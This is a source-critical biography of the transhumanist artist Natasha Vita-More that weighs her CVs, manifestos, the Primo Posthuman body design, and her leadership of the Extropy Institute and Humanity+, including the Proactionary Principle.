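# Natasha Vita-More: her career as artist, scholar and leader in the transhumanist movement

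## Her career in outline, from her CVs and official biographies

Natasha Vita-More is an American artist, designer and author who has promoted transhumanism since the 1980s. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. She worked under the name Nancie Clark until the 1990s. She is best known for Primo Posthuman, a 1990s conceptual design for a future whole-body prosthetic, and for leading two transhumanist organisations, the Extropy Institute and Humanity+. The philosopher Max More founded the Extropy Institute, a non-profit, in 1990. Humanity+ began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association.

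Her work repeatedly uses the terms "transhuman" and "posthuman". A transhuman is a person in transition from today's human biology to a technologically altered form, so someone alive today can claim to be one. A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities would far exceed those of present humans. A transhumanist is a person who supports transhumanism, whether or not technology has altered her body.

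The outline below follows the dates in Vita-More's nineteen-page *CV Natasha Vita-More, PhD* (2023). Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* is the source for her departure as executive director in 2024.

| Years | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Bachelor of fine arts, University of Memphis |
| 1975–76 | Performance art in Ravenna, Italy |
| 1979–80 | Filmmaker in residence, University of Colorado |
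| 1980s and 1990s | Video and conceptual art, a cable television programme, manifestos, Primo Posthuman |
| 2002–05 | President of the Extropy Institute (other records give other years) |
| 2006 | Master's degree in future studies, University of Houston |
| 2008 and 2012 | Master of philosophy and doctorate, University of Plymouth |
| 2011–18 | Chair of Humanity+ |
| 2013–20 | Professor, University of Advancing Technology, Arizona |
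| 2015 | Paper on memory in worms cooled to a glass-like solid and revived |
| 2018–24 | Executive director of Humanity+ |
| Since August 2024 | President emeritus of Humanity+; work on longevity and AI |

Nearly all of these dates come from Vita-More herself. Her shorter CV, *Natasha Vita-More Ph.D*, covers much the same ground; it is undated but includes events of 2023. Many organisations also publish biographies of her, but these are not independent sources. In *Education & Achievements*, on her own website, Vita-More writes that she is "not a seasoned scientist" but an innovator who produces projects. The same passage appears in the third person in *Dr. Natasha Vita-More*, her adviser profile at the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Sentences from the same statement, still in the first person, appear in *Natasha Vita-More*, an entry in Coursalytics'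 directory of executive courses. When such pages agree, it is most likely because they draw on the same text.

Vita-More's CVs are good evidence of what she counts as her work and how she wants others to see it, and that picture has changed over time. While she was a doctoral student, Leonardo, an organisation for art and science, introduced her in its profile *Natasha Vita-More* as a "media artist and normative futurist". By 2023 she was calling herself a "professor, author, scientist, and innovator". Digital University, a Warsaw company that supplies speakers, describes her in its current profile, *Natasha Vita-More*, as a "Human-AI theorist" with thirty years of experience across artificial intelligence and related fields. The earliest talk or publication in her long CV with AI in its title is a conference talk from 2006, so the thirty years must include earlier projects in which AI was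 one component, such as Primo Posthuman.

A CV cannot show whether a post was salaried, how much work it involved, or whether the institution would describe it in the same words. For example, Vita-More writes at the front of the long CV that she won the "1991 Los Angeles County Council elections", but the chronology lists "Elected City Council and Director of Media Green Party" for 1990 to 1992. The county has a board of supervisors, not a council. Green Party branches in California elect their own county councils, so she more likely means a seat on a party body. There are also obvious errors, such as a theatre membership dated from 1886.

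### Education before Plymouth

Vita-More first trained as a studio artist, taking a degree in painting, printmaking and sculpture at Memphis, with honours by her own account. She wrote her thesis on Navajo mysticism as a subject for fine art. In the shorter CV, she also lists performance among her degree subjects.

She spent time at the Accademia di Belle Arti in Ravenna, but her exact standing there is unclear. Her long CV lists her as a visiting scholar in 1975, then as an artist in residence and assistant teacher in 1976. The Lifeboat Foundation puts her there in 1977, working towards a master's degree in performance art. An older profile on the digital-art site Rhizome, *Natasha Vita-More*, lists an "Art Masters Program". None of these entries records a completed degree, and in both CVs she writes "awarded" beside Memphis, Houston and Plymouth but not beside Ravenna. The evidence supports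 postgraduate study in the mid-1970s, but not a qualification.

Back in the United States she worked in Telluride, a Colorado mountain town with a well-known film festival. By her account, she taught art at Rocky Mountain College there in 1978, and according to the Lifeboat Foundation she also started a commercial design firm. The film residency at the University of Colorado followed in 1979–80. She lists it under education, though a residency is ordinarily a place to work rather than a degree course. It marks a turn towards film. In 1985 and 1986 she reported on the Telluride festival for the *Hollywood Reporter*, a trade paper, and she lists further residencies at Zoetrope Studios, a film company, and EZTV, a Los Angeles video centre.

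Both CVs list her as a visiting lecturer in social sciences and future studies at the University of California from 1985 to 1989. The Rhizome profile lists future studies at UCLA Extension, the Los Angeles campus's continuing-education arm, among the courses she took, so she may have both studied and lectured. That older entry at least confirms that she took classes in the field, but only her own account supports the lectureship. She later earned two vocational certificates, in paralegal research in 1992 and in sports nutrition and personal training in 2002.

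Vita-More took her master's degree, in future studies at the University of Houston, more than thirty years after her first degree. Future studies, also called foresight, trains people to help organisations prepare for change. University of Houston's *Future Studies Degree* traces the programme back to 1974, at the university's Clear Lake campus, and dates its move to the College of Technology to 2005. Vita-More was a student on the programme from 2003 or 2004 until 2006, and the move during her studies probably explains why her long CV lists the degree under a school of human sciences and humanities on one page and under the College of Technology on another. Her thesis was a strategic plan for a non-profit futures organisation. She also won a student award from the programme in 2005 for a series of podcasts on the future.

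### The University of Advancing Technology

Her only long job that looks like regular academic employment was at the University of Advancing Technology, a small for-profit college in Tempe, Arizona. The college called her its "Human Enhancement & Emerging Technology Professor" in a blog post about a documentary in which she appeared, titled *Human Enhancement & Emerging Technology Professor Dr. Natasha Vita-More Featured in "Inhuman"*. The blog post confirms that she taught there, but not when she began or what else she did.

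Descriptions of what Vita-More taught vary. Her shorter CV lists technology, social science, ethics and business innovation. *Natasha Vita-More*, a profile from Closer to Truth, an American television series on science and philosophy, places her in "design, media arts, and theory". *Natasha Vita-More, Ph.D*, from the longevity organisation Lifespan.io, connects her work in ethics with students of computer science, cybersecurity, robotics, gaming and business. These descriptions suggest that she taught the humanities side of a technical curriculum, largely to students who were at the college to study other subjects.

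From 2015 she also worked on the Student Innovation Project. According to University of Advancing Technology's *student innovation projects*, undergraduates officially begin the project in their second year and include it in their portfolios; the college compares it to a master's thesis at other institutions. She was also responsible for the graduate programme. An undated archive page, University of Advancing Technology's *master of science ARCHIVE*, does not mention her but lists degrees including advancing computer science, game production and management, information assurance, and technology leadership, with a minimum of 36 credits, half of them in a common core. If the same degrees were offered during her time there, she oversaw a handful of applied technology degrees.

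Vita-More's own records disagree about when she started at the college. The Lifeboat Foundation gives 2012, her long CV gives 2013, and her shorter CV gives both 2013 and 2014, under different headings on the same page. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology of the movement's writings that she edited with More, already calls her a professor at the college in its note on the editors. She had therefore started by 2013, which fits both of the earlier dates. The 2014 date is too late unless it marks a change in the terms of her appointment.

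Her time as graduate chair is harder to date because her CVs disagree. The long CV gives 2014 to 2018. The shorter one gives 2018 to 2020 and lists her simply as a professor from 2014 to 2018. A biography that the Lifeboat Foundation posted with an interview gives her title as "Program Lead of Graduate Studies" and also names her as chair of Humanity+, an office that she dates to 2011–2018. The interview comes from the World Business Dialogue, a conference at the University of Cologne that she places in March 2017. So she was probably leading graduate studies before 2018, as the long CV indicates. However, leading a programme and chairing it may not have been the same job, and if the college made her chair only in 2018, each CV would be partly right. The college's staff records or an old catalogue, rather than more biographies, could settle the matter.

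All these sources agree that she left in 2020, and her own website describes her as retired from the college. Two undated biographies, written at least partly in the present tense, are poor evidence of when the post ended. Lifespan.io still presents her as a current professor, and the Lifeboat Foundation describes the post as current in its first paragraph but as finished further down.

### Visits, fellowships and advisory roles

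At most of the other universities named in her biographies, Vita-More had a smaller role than a teaching job. In the long CV, she writes that she has lectured at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Virginia Commonwealth, Cambridge, Aalto in Finland and the Polytechnic in Hong Kong. Many of the occasions appear in her own list of talks. She spoke at a conference at Harvard's Divinity School in October 2016, a symposium at Stanford in March 2013, and a conference on ageing in 2007 and a debate in 2017, both at Cambridge. Her 2003 talk at Yale was at a conference of the World Transhumanist Association. Her talk in Hong Kong in December 2011 was at a conference of Humanity+, which she already chaired by her own dates. These events were held on university premises, but her own movement organised some of them. She also calls herself a visiting lecturer at several of the same institutions, so she may have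 taught classes that she does not list.

Vita-More has been a Distinguished Senior Fellow at Florida Atlantic University's Center for the Future Mind since 2022, though on one page of the long CV she places the centre at Florida International University. Florida Atlantic still listed her in March 2026, in a group of fellows separate from the professors, who are listed with their departments. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram and the former congressman Jerry McNerney hold the same title. The fellowship therefore looks like an honorary affiliation rather than a faculty job.

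She founded the Center for Transhumanist Studies, which offers online courses and live classes. Humanity+ describes it as an affiliate. Both of her CVs give 2020 as the founding year, Coursalytics gives 2021, and the Lifeboat Foundation gives 2010, which may be a misprint for 2020.

She has also held many advisory titles. From 2010 she advised the policy, law and ethics track at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation that did not grant degrees. That role ended in 2012 or 2013, depending on the source. She was a visiting scholar at 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company that researches the preservation of tissue by cooling. Since 2000 she has advised Alcor, a cryonics organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Since 2008 she has been a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging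 Technologies, a think tank close to the transhumanist movement. These titles show that she moved in circles where longevity, cryonics and futurism overlapped, but give little indication of how she spent her working time.

### Work since 2024

Since leaving the Humanity+ directorship, Vita-More has divided her public work between longevity and artificial intelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, in 2024 she founded 4-ENCORE, a project on lifestyle routines for a longer life, such as exercise, nutrition and rest. On her website in August 2026, she listed herself as faculty at the Geneva College of Longevity Science, a scientific adviser to Lifespan.io and a board member of Beneficial AGI, a group concerned with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work). Longevity Alliance's *Dr. Natasha Vita-More*, in a copy from June 2026, also lists the Geneva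 post. Neither page indicates how much teaching the post involves.

Digital University credits her with a 2025 paper, "What AGI Wants", which takes up themes from a talk she gave at the first AGI conference in 2008. She also founded the Human+ AI Project, which stages debates between people who disagree about advanced AI. Its first event took place online on 9 January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a self-described transhumanist, confirms that she interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the opening and then debated with Max More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

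In that dispute, the Human+ AI Project's page *human ai* objects to two of Yudkowsky's images, the "paperclip maximizer" (an imagined AI that consumes the world in pursuit of a trivial goal) and the "black box" (a system whose workings nobody can inspect). In the project's view, these images assume rigid goals, leave out feedback and human oversight, and turn a possibility into a certainty. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky argued in the debate that developers do not know how or why present language models do what they do, and that a superintelligence built by the same methods would end in human extinction. The project's objection has force against his certainty, but it does less to answer his point about inspection, because oversight is harder when nobody can see why a system acts as it does. Vita-More's remark to the other speakers, "We're not aligned," was about the speakers themselves,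 who she said had known each other for decades.

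## The art, the manifestos and the body design, in texts of the time

### Performance, film and television

Vita-More was a performance artist who often worked outdoors before she led organisations or staged debates about AI. In her older Rhizome profile, she lists pieces in the Amazon jungle in 1978, on the Navajo reservation in 1980 and at a volcano on Maui in 1981. She also took part in a 1979 project in which, by her account, thirty artists and thirty scientists spent a week brainstorming.

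The early piece "Breaking Away" is central to her later account of transhumanist art. She wrote it and performed it at Red Rocks, an open-air amphitheatre in Colorado, and Don Yannacito of the University of Colorado's film programme filmed it. In *Extropic Art Manifesto of Transhumanist Arts*, a page from her 2003 website that survives in a 2008 copy, she describes its story as humanity breaking away from its biological restraints and from Earth's gravity. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), to which she contributed, presents the film as the beginning of transhumanist art and dates it to 1980, while the Rhizome profile dates it to 1979. Her film residency spanned both years, so she may have performed the piece in 1979 and finished the film in 1980. The theme suits the later label, but both descriptions were written more than twenty years afterwards, so they are not evidence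 of how she billed the piece at the time.

She then made videos in Los Angeles. "2 Women in B&W" received special recognition from Women in Video in 1985 or 1986. "T- and Counting", which reached the United States Film Festival in 1992 or 1993, was a tribute to people she admired, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the critic Susan Sontag. By the 1990s her titles referred more plainly to space and the remaking of the body. She performed "Spacegirls" in 1992 and "The Automorpher" in 1996, both at Electronic Cafe International.

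She also produced and hosted TransCentury Update, a cable television programme in Los Angeles and Telluride. FM-2030, a futurist born F. M. Esfandiary who lectured at UCLA, advised her on it. Her list of subjects includes biotechnology, life extension, AI, cryonics, space exploration, ethics, body sculpting and the World Wide Web, so it must partly describe episodes from the 1990s. The Extropy Institute says this "talking head show" had an audience of more than 100,000 but gives no basis for the figure. None of these accounts names a guest.

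Sources disagree more about when the programme ran than about the dates of any other early work. Vita-More's 2003 website says it began in 1985. The Extropy Institute dates it from 1985 to 1994. Her long CV gives 1987 to 1998 in one place and 1986 to 1994 in another, and the Rhizome profile, which lists it as "Transhuman UPdate", gives 1987 to 1999. The safest years to cite are 1987 to 1994, which all the ranges include. Broadcast listings or dated tapes could settle the other years.

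### An old word and a newer movement

Vita-More researched the history of the word "transhuman" with Winifred Clark between 1988 and 1995. In a note to *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (2020), a page on the Humanity+ website, she traces it to Dante, who used the Italian verb *transumanar* for passing beyond the human condition. T. S. Eliot wrote of a process by which the human is "transhumanised" in his play *The Cocktail Party* (1949). The biologist Julian Huxley titled an essay "Transhumanism" in the 1950s, but he meant "man remaining man", a humanity that fulfils itself without becoming something else.

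Vita-More's sense of the word "transhuman" owes most to FM-2030. By her account, he was teaching an evolutionary idea of the transhuman in New York in 1966. In his book *Are You a Transhuman?*, "transhumans" are the people who will move smoothly into an age of new technologies and values. According to the Extropy Institute, the two met in Los Angeles in the early 1980s and held gatherings that brought together his students and people who came to see her work at the video centre EZTV. He later commented on a draft of her 1997 manifesto.

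She herself makes the narrower claim that she founded and named an art movement. The Extropy Institute dates the founding to 1982, while the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, gives 1983 in its biography of her. The Extropy Institute also gives the original name as "TransArt" and says that people in the movement called themselves "transhumans" until the word "transhumanist" caught on in the late 1980s. On that account, the name "transhumanist art" is probably newer than the movement.

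The earliest dated use of the name found so far is from 30 August 1996. In *TH Extropians and TH Artists Alert*, a message to two transhumanist mailing lists, Vita-More invited contributions to a "Transhumanist Art" website. She asked for images, essays and poems, and welcomed scientists because she counted any creative individual as an artist. No copy of a statement, exhibition programme or press notice from the 1980s has been found under either name. The 1980s publications in her long CV are all film-festival reports for the *Hollywood Reporter*. Her press list, *Interviews*, begins with a 1987 story in a Telluride newspaper about her appearance in *Interview* magazine.

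This absence is weak evidence against her account, because the publications are a selection and little from the small video galleries of the 1980s is now online. But it means the 1980s date rests on her word and on biographies and organisations close to her. A document from those years would also matter to art historians, because according to *Bioart*, an article in the journal *Teknokultura*, writers have only recently linked transhumanist theory explicitly to works of art.

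### Three texts and their dates

Vita-More's early writings on transhumanist art survive in three main texts, which are easy to confuse because she revised them and reused their titles.

The first is the Transhumanist Art Statement. In August 1998, *Transhumanist Art Statement 2.0* announced a revision of versions "first written in 1981-82". In October, in *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (1998), Vita-More posted a text of the statement and called it her definition of transhumanism in 1983. The revisions make it hard to know what she wrote in the 1980s, and are a larger problem than the difference in dates, which is unremarkable after fifteen years. The October text, three short paragraphs about extending life, merging art with technology and seeking "more critical thinking and less mysticism", came two months after version 2.0. She had also revised the statement by January 1997, when she quoted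 a passage from it about "Extropic Art", since the Extropy Institute dates the coining of "extropy" to 1988.

The second text is the Extropic Art Manifesto, dated 1 January 1997. Vita-More posted it on 19 January in *ART: Extropic Art Manifesto*, where she said she was "launching" it and asked for signatures. She wrote that extropic art grew out of transhumanist art and drew on both her own ideas and Max More's philosophy. She thanked seven people, including More, FM-2030 and the economist Robin Hanson, for editorial comments and "fine tuning". The manifesto describes artists who will use technology to reshape their minds and bodies, and lists reversing ageing, self-ownership and exploring the universe among their concerns.

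The third, the "Transhuman Statement (Manifesto) 1983", appears at the foot of the Humanity+ page. It shares no sentence with the art statement of October 1998. After a new opening verse, however, it follows the 1997 manifesto almost paragraph by paragraph:

| Extropic Art Manifesto, January 1997 | "Transhuman Statement (Manifesto) 1983" |
|---|---|
| "My art reflects my vision" | "My life reflects my vision" |
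| "Extropic Artists design with electronics" | "Transhumanists invent and design with technology" |
| "We indelibly engrave extropic memes" | "We indelibly engrave longevity memes" |
| "Art influences social and cultural change" | "Each person influences social and cultural change" |
| "whether artefact or non-form" | "whether artefact or non-form" |

The wording of the "1983" text shows that someone adapted it from a text about art. It is about how people live, yet it keeps the sentence "Our criteria for art remain open". It also follows "Transhumanists encourage" with "and emphasizes", a singular verb that doesn't agree with its plural subject. In the manifesto of January 1997, the earliest known version of the text about art, the subject is "Extropic Art" and the verb is correct.

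The surviving wording of the "1983" adaptation is most likely that of its second version, from 1998. The January 1997 manifesto has "expanding life and reversing aging, self-ownership and liberty", while the "1983" text has only "extending life". The shorter wording also appears in a version of the manifesto that Vita-More posted on 18 May 2001, in *Re: Extropic interplanetary Art*. The Humanity+ page marks its text as version 1 of 1983 and version 2 of 1998, and a 1998 revision would fall between the 1997 manifesto and the 2001 post.

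None of this rules out a 1983 text. The 1997 manifesto could have taken sentences from a lost early statement, and the "1983" text could preserve some of them. But Vita-More's posts make it less likely that the "1983" text as a whole preserves early wording. In October 1998, to show other transhumanists how she had defined transhumanism in 1983, she posted the art statement. If she did write something in 1983, the art statement is the better guide to its contents, even after its revisions.

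The original 1997 manifesto survives, so later versions can be compared with it. By May 2001 Vita-More had changed "creativity and rationality" to "creativity and sensibility" and "imagination and reason" to "imagination and insight". She had also cut the paragraphs on extropic artists and self-transformation and added one on artists as communicators, but the text was still dated 1997. The art website 391 reproduces a version of this later wording as *The Extropic Art Manifesto*, dated 1 January 1997, and e-flux Conversations' *Feminist art manifestos* also presents the later wording as written in 1997. Vita-More seems to date a text by when she began it, so the "1983" statement can't be reliably quoted as the language of 1983 without an early copy.

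### The words aboard Cassini

In October 1997 NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft towards Saturn with a disc of signatures from the public. Vita-More has said that her writing is on the disc, but her account of what it holds has changed. Even before the launch, she used the signature line of her post *Re: SPACE: Cassini Mission Consequences* (1997) to advertise a press release claiming that the Extropic Art Manifesto "orbits Saturn". In *Cassini Update*, in July 1998, she claimed only that the words "We are transhumans" and "memetic excerpts" from the manifesto were on board. By May 2001 she was describing a CD that contained the manifesto itself, and she printed the reworded version beneath. On her 2003 website she made the claim directly after introducing the older art statement, as though that were the text in space.

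Of the three texts, only the 1997 manifesto contains the words "We are transhumans". The "1983" text begins "I am transhuman", and the version of the art statement she posted in October 1998 contains neither phrase. The Foresight Institute also names the 1997 manifesto. If any of her writing flew, it was all or part of that manifesto.

The rules of the signature project make it unlikely that the disk carried a complete manifesto. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, published them in *Public Invited to Send a Message in a Bottle* (1996). People had to send their signatures on plain postcards, not by e-mail, by 1 January 1997, which is also the date on the manifesto. Vita-More was still gathering signatories on 19 January. In *Signatures from Earth Board Spacecraft to Saturn* (1997), JPL reported that volunteers had scanned more than 616,400 signatures from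 81 countries. Many arrived with poems, messages, artwork and music, "but only the signatures were stored on the disk".

Some marks other than ordinary signatures did reach the disc. The Los Angeles Times' *Saturn Spacecraft to Lift Off With Signature Load* mentions toddlers' scrawls, baby footprints and pets' paw prints. The artist Eduardo Kac sent an ink drawing that also served as his signature, and the Archive of Digital Art's *Monogram* documents it as part of the disc. The Space Show, a radio programme, reports that the names and messages it collected from listeners were scanned onto the disc too. A short phrase next to Vita-More's signature on a postcard could have been scanned in the same way, which would fit both JPL's account and her modest description of 1998.

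Someone could still check, because JPL had ten copies of the disc made. One is in JPL's archive and eight are in museums. The copy that flew burned up when Cassini plunged into Saturn's atmosphere in September 2017.

### Primo Posthuman

"The Automorpher" and the 1997 manifesto both use Vita-More's word "automorph", which means to sculpt one's own mind and body deliberately. Primo Posthuman applies the idea to the entire body, but exists only as diagrams and descriptions. In her long CV, Vita-More calls it a "prototype", by which she means a concept rather than the working model an engineer would expect.

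In the 2020 manifesto she describes the body as partly biological and able to regenerate, with AI and nanomedicine to maintain it. She offers it as an alternative to a human body that is frail or no longer works. The parts she describes depend on quite different technologies:

- **The Metabrain.** This AI prosthesis would connect to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory. Vita-More calls it a "tertiary brain", an addition to those two. It would help the brain where it falters, store memories and increase intelligence.
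- **The materials.** She expects molecular assembly to help build the body. This is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that construct objects molecule by molecule, and she cites his book *Engines of Creation*.
- **Digestion.** The design extends to the gut, which would work in a more environmentally friendly way.
- **Other platforms.** In later versions a person could exist in more than one kind of body. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov, in *Transhumanist Natasha Vita-More on Whole Body Prosthetic* (2013), introduced the project with the phrase "Networked Avatar Bodies". Vita-More took the body design further in her doctoral thesis, *Life Expansion* (2012).

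The design had a modest basis in existing medicine. Surgeons implanted an artificial heart in 1969, as the Extropy Institute notes in its timeline of transhumanism. But replacing a whole body would require much more. The Metabrain would have to exchange memories and thoughts with living tissue, molecular assembly would have to work at the scale of a body, and a person would have to remain the same person on another platform. These were all speculative in the 1990s, and in 2020 Vita-More still wrote about what the Metabrain and the nanotechnology "could" do.

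Like the manifestos, the design has no settled date. She gives both 1996 and 1997 in the 2020 manifesto. The Extropy Institute's FAQ gives 2000 and 2003, and the Rhizome profile gives 2003. Some of the later dates probably belong to successive versions. She advertised "Primo 3M+ 2001" in the signature line of her message *Re: Extropic interplanetary Art* of 16 May 2001, and her press list includes a March 2002 article about "Primo 3M+2002", her "newest creation".

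The 2001 signature line is the earliest dated mention of the design by name. The signature lines in her posts from 1997 and 1998 promote her book, her websites and the manifesto, but not Primo. She may well have begun the design in 1996 or 1997, since an e-mail signature need not list all of an artist's projects. She was already writing about redesigned bodies by then, in the manifesto.

### Readings and criticism

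Critics have paid more attention to how the new body looks than to whether it could work. In *Do You Have the Human V.2.0 Upgrade?*, published on Rhizome, Ryan Griffis introduced the project as a plan for living forever "while looking like super-models". He compared its diagrams to car advertisements and ended by warning readers that the project was not satire. The joke contains a serious objection, because if people could take any form, it would be odd for the first model of the posthuman to follow the beauty standards and sales language of around 2000.

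Vita-More insists that the design is for people whose bodies fail them, which explains why someone might want a replacement body, but not why it should look the way it does. Her publicity had also invited the comparison. She subtitled the 2001 version "Future Physique", and the Foresight Institute's biography promised "a fun-filled and highly informative ride".

*Transhumanisme*, a French-language article, argues that people once treated the body as the site of identity and culture, while body hackers and transhumanists treat it as architecture that they can alter at will. Its example of the promised result is Primo Posthuman, a body that is more comfortable and performs better. Vita-More has since written something close to a reply in the 2020 manifesto: "Simply adding gadgetry to our bodies will not make us modern or evolved." She also includes an awareness of personal identity in her account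 of the transhuman and defends a right to refuse enhancement. This answers the charge that she ignores identity, but not the question of how much of an identity would survive the loss of the body that shaped it.

Feminist writers and editors have also featured Vita-More's work. Her CV lists the design's appearance in Francesca Ferrando's "A Feminist Genealogy of Posthuman Aesthetics" (2016). In *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* (2013), Ferrando, a philosopher, had objected that "posthuman" was used as an umbrella term for movements that differ in important ways, including transhumanism. The design's inclusion in the genealogy therefore need not imply agreement with Vita-More's transhumanist aims.

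The 1997 manifesto doesn't mention women or gender in either its original or its reworded version, so the case for calling it feminist, as e-flux Conversations did, has to come from outside the text. The Extropy Institute's FAQ offers more support, since its section on transhumanist culture predicts that people will change sex and gender at will and invent new ones.

Vita-More has taken issue with one of the best-known feminist accounts of technology and the body, the theorist Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto", which ends with the line "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess." Vita-More heads a section of the 2020 manifesto "I Would Rather be a Transhuman than a Cyborg". She complains that Haraway, like the engineers Steve Mann and Kevin Warwick, has yet to address life extension. She is right that their interests differ, but this is a weak criticism of Haraway, who used the cyborg to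 question the boundaries between human, animal and machine and was not proposing a way to live longer.

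## Leading the Extropy Institute and Humanity+, from the organisations' records

### The Green Party seat

In the 2020 manifesto, Vita-More also traces transhumanist politics to 1992, when she says she ran on the Green Party ticket in Los Angeles County for "County Councilperson" in the 28th State Senate District. She writes that her platform endorsed technology as a way to deal with pollution and climate change. Her long CV instead lists her on a "City Council" from 1990 to 1992.

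The seat was a party position, not a public office. The Green Party of Los Angeles County describes its County Council as the local party's governing body, which registered Greens elect. In the 1990s they voted by State Senate district, which explains why she names one, and in 1992 they had 46 seats to fill. Los Angeles County's *Catalog of Statement of Votes Cast* (1992), an index to the official returns for the 2 June primary, lists a Green contest for the 28th Senate District among other parties' committee races, separately from the races for the county's Board of Supervisors. The party's council races go to a vote only when candidates outnumber seats, so this one was probably competitive.

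The index does not name candidates, so it confirms the contest but not her victory. The returns, which run to six pages for her district, could show whether she won. She is not on the Green Party's list *Greens holding elected office, July 1, 1992 (20)*, which covers public posts as minor as a seat on a local planning group. Her absence would be expected if her seat was internal to the party. The year 1992 is better supported than the CV's earlier dates, because the local party's list of council elections begins then.

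Vita-More left the Greens. In an August 2002 mailing-list post, she blamed "in-house squabbles" that kept her from getting much work done, and said the party had since become anti-technology.

### How she came to lead the Extropy Institute

The Extropy Institute grew out of a magazine called *Extropy*. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, gives the fullest critical account of the institute's early years. Hughes, a sociologist who later became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), wrote from a rival wing of the movement. By his account, Max More was born Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford, helped pioneer cryonics in England and then moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate. There he and a fellow student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started *Extropy* in 1988. The institute dates its founding to 1990, while Hughes gives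 1992.

More supplied the institute's philosophy in his Extropian Principles, which called for boundless expansion, self-transformation and "spontaneous order", the idea that voluntary exchange organises a society better than a state can. In 2000 he replaced spontaneous order with a milder commitment to an "open society". The institute's e-mail list, which began in 1991, drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met. Hughes cites a poll from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of extropians were male and 56 per cent of those who answered called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The Observer (1995) called More the "prime mover", and Hughes warned that the group had a reputation as a cult built around one man's thinking.

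According to Humanity+, Vita-More met More in 1992. They later married. She first took part in the institute's conferences as an artist, according to Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*. She is not in the programme for the first conference, in 1994, but she sat on a panel about art in 1995 and one about gender in 1997, and presented "DNA Breakout! A Sensorial Mix" in 1999. At the fifth conference, in 2001, she introduced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, an alliance to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against their opponents. A news report that Hughes quotes named among those opponents the Green Party, for which she had stood nine years earlier.

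The dates of her presidency vary even within one document. On different pages of her long CV, Vita-More gives 2002–05, 2002–06 and 2003–06. The older Rhizome profile gives 2000–05, and Humanity+ says that she became president soon after 1992 and served until the institute closed in 2004. Documents from the time rule out some of these:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | More signs a message to members as president |
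| February 2004 | Two press releases name Vita-More as president |
| November 2005 | More signs a message as chairman |
| 3 May 2006 | Vita-More signs the closure letter as president |

In the first of these messages, *ExI memberships*, More also wrote that he wanted the institute to depend less on him. Vita-More therefore took over after October 2000 and was still in office in May 2006. The dates 2002–06 fit best, although only her own CV supports 2002 as the starting year.

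### The Vital Progress Summit

Her main project as president was the Extropy Institute's response to *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. The council considered what might happen if people used biotechnology for purposes other than treating disease, and how the new techniques might aid or alter several human pursuits that it thought generally good. Its chair, Leon Kass, was already a well-known opponent of enhancement. The Institute called the report "ultraconservative".

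Vita-More chaired the Vital Progress Summit, which took place entirely online from 15 to 29 February 2004. Speakers contributed keynote statements, and participants debated them on the summit's website. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), Ray Kurzweil called technology a "double-edged sword" that brings longer lives and new dangers. The thirteen advertised keynote speakers also included More, Marvin Minsky, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. None of them was a member of the council, so the debate was largely among people who already opposed its report.

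Vita-More based her own argument on consent, saying that nobody had the right to make others enter old age "crippled or feeble" when research might prevent it. In the version on the institute's conference page, she added that ethics must come first and that enhancement should be available to everyone who wants it.

The institute had settled the new principle's name and purpose before the summit developed the idea. Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), dated the day before the summit opened, promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators may act against a possible harm before science has established its cause. By May, *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), a post on the longevity news site Fight Aging!, was describing the new principle as an idea that came together at the summit and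 that More had put into words.

### The Proactionary Principle and the burden of proof

More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, names himself as the author and credits the summit's keynotes and discussions as his basis. Vita-More's part was to chair the event and promote the result. The principle begins from the claim that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". When someone proposes a restriction, it asks decision-makers to do four things:

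- judge risks and opportunities by the available science, not popular perception;
- count the costs of the restriction, including the benefits people would lose;
- choose measures in proportion to how likely and how large the effects are;
- protect people's freedom to experiment, innovate and progress.

The first draft then adds seven more detailed rules. The most important one places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, whereas the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a well-known statement of the precautionary principle, places it on the proponent of the new activity.

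More argues that caution can also do harm. A ban on a pesticide may protect some people from traces of the chemical while making food scarcer or more expensive for others. He argues that a strict precautionary rule would have prevented water chlorination, electricity generation and X-rays. This is a good argument against requiring proof of complete safety, which one of the formulations he quotes does require. It has less force against the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is limited to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to cost-effective measures. More acknowledges the difference but rejects every version of the principle.

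The main objection is that his rule requires evidence that may arrive too late. Some harms, such as cancers that take decades to develop, become visible only after a product is in wide use. Under the draft, restrictions would be considered only where an effect has both "significant probability and severity", so an unlikely catastrophe could fail the test however severe it was. The draft gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones only for choosing between restrictions. Two years before the summit, Hughes had complained that extropians tended to dismiss catastrophic risks.

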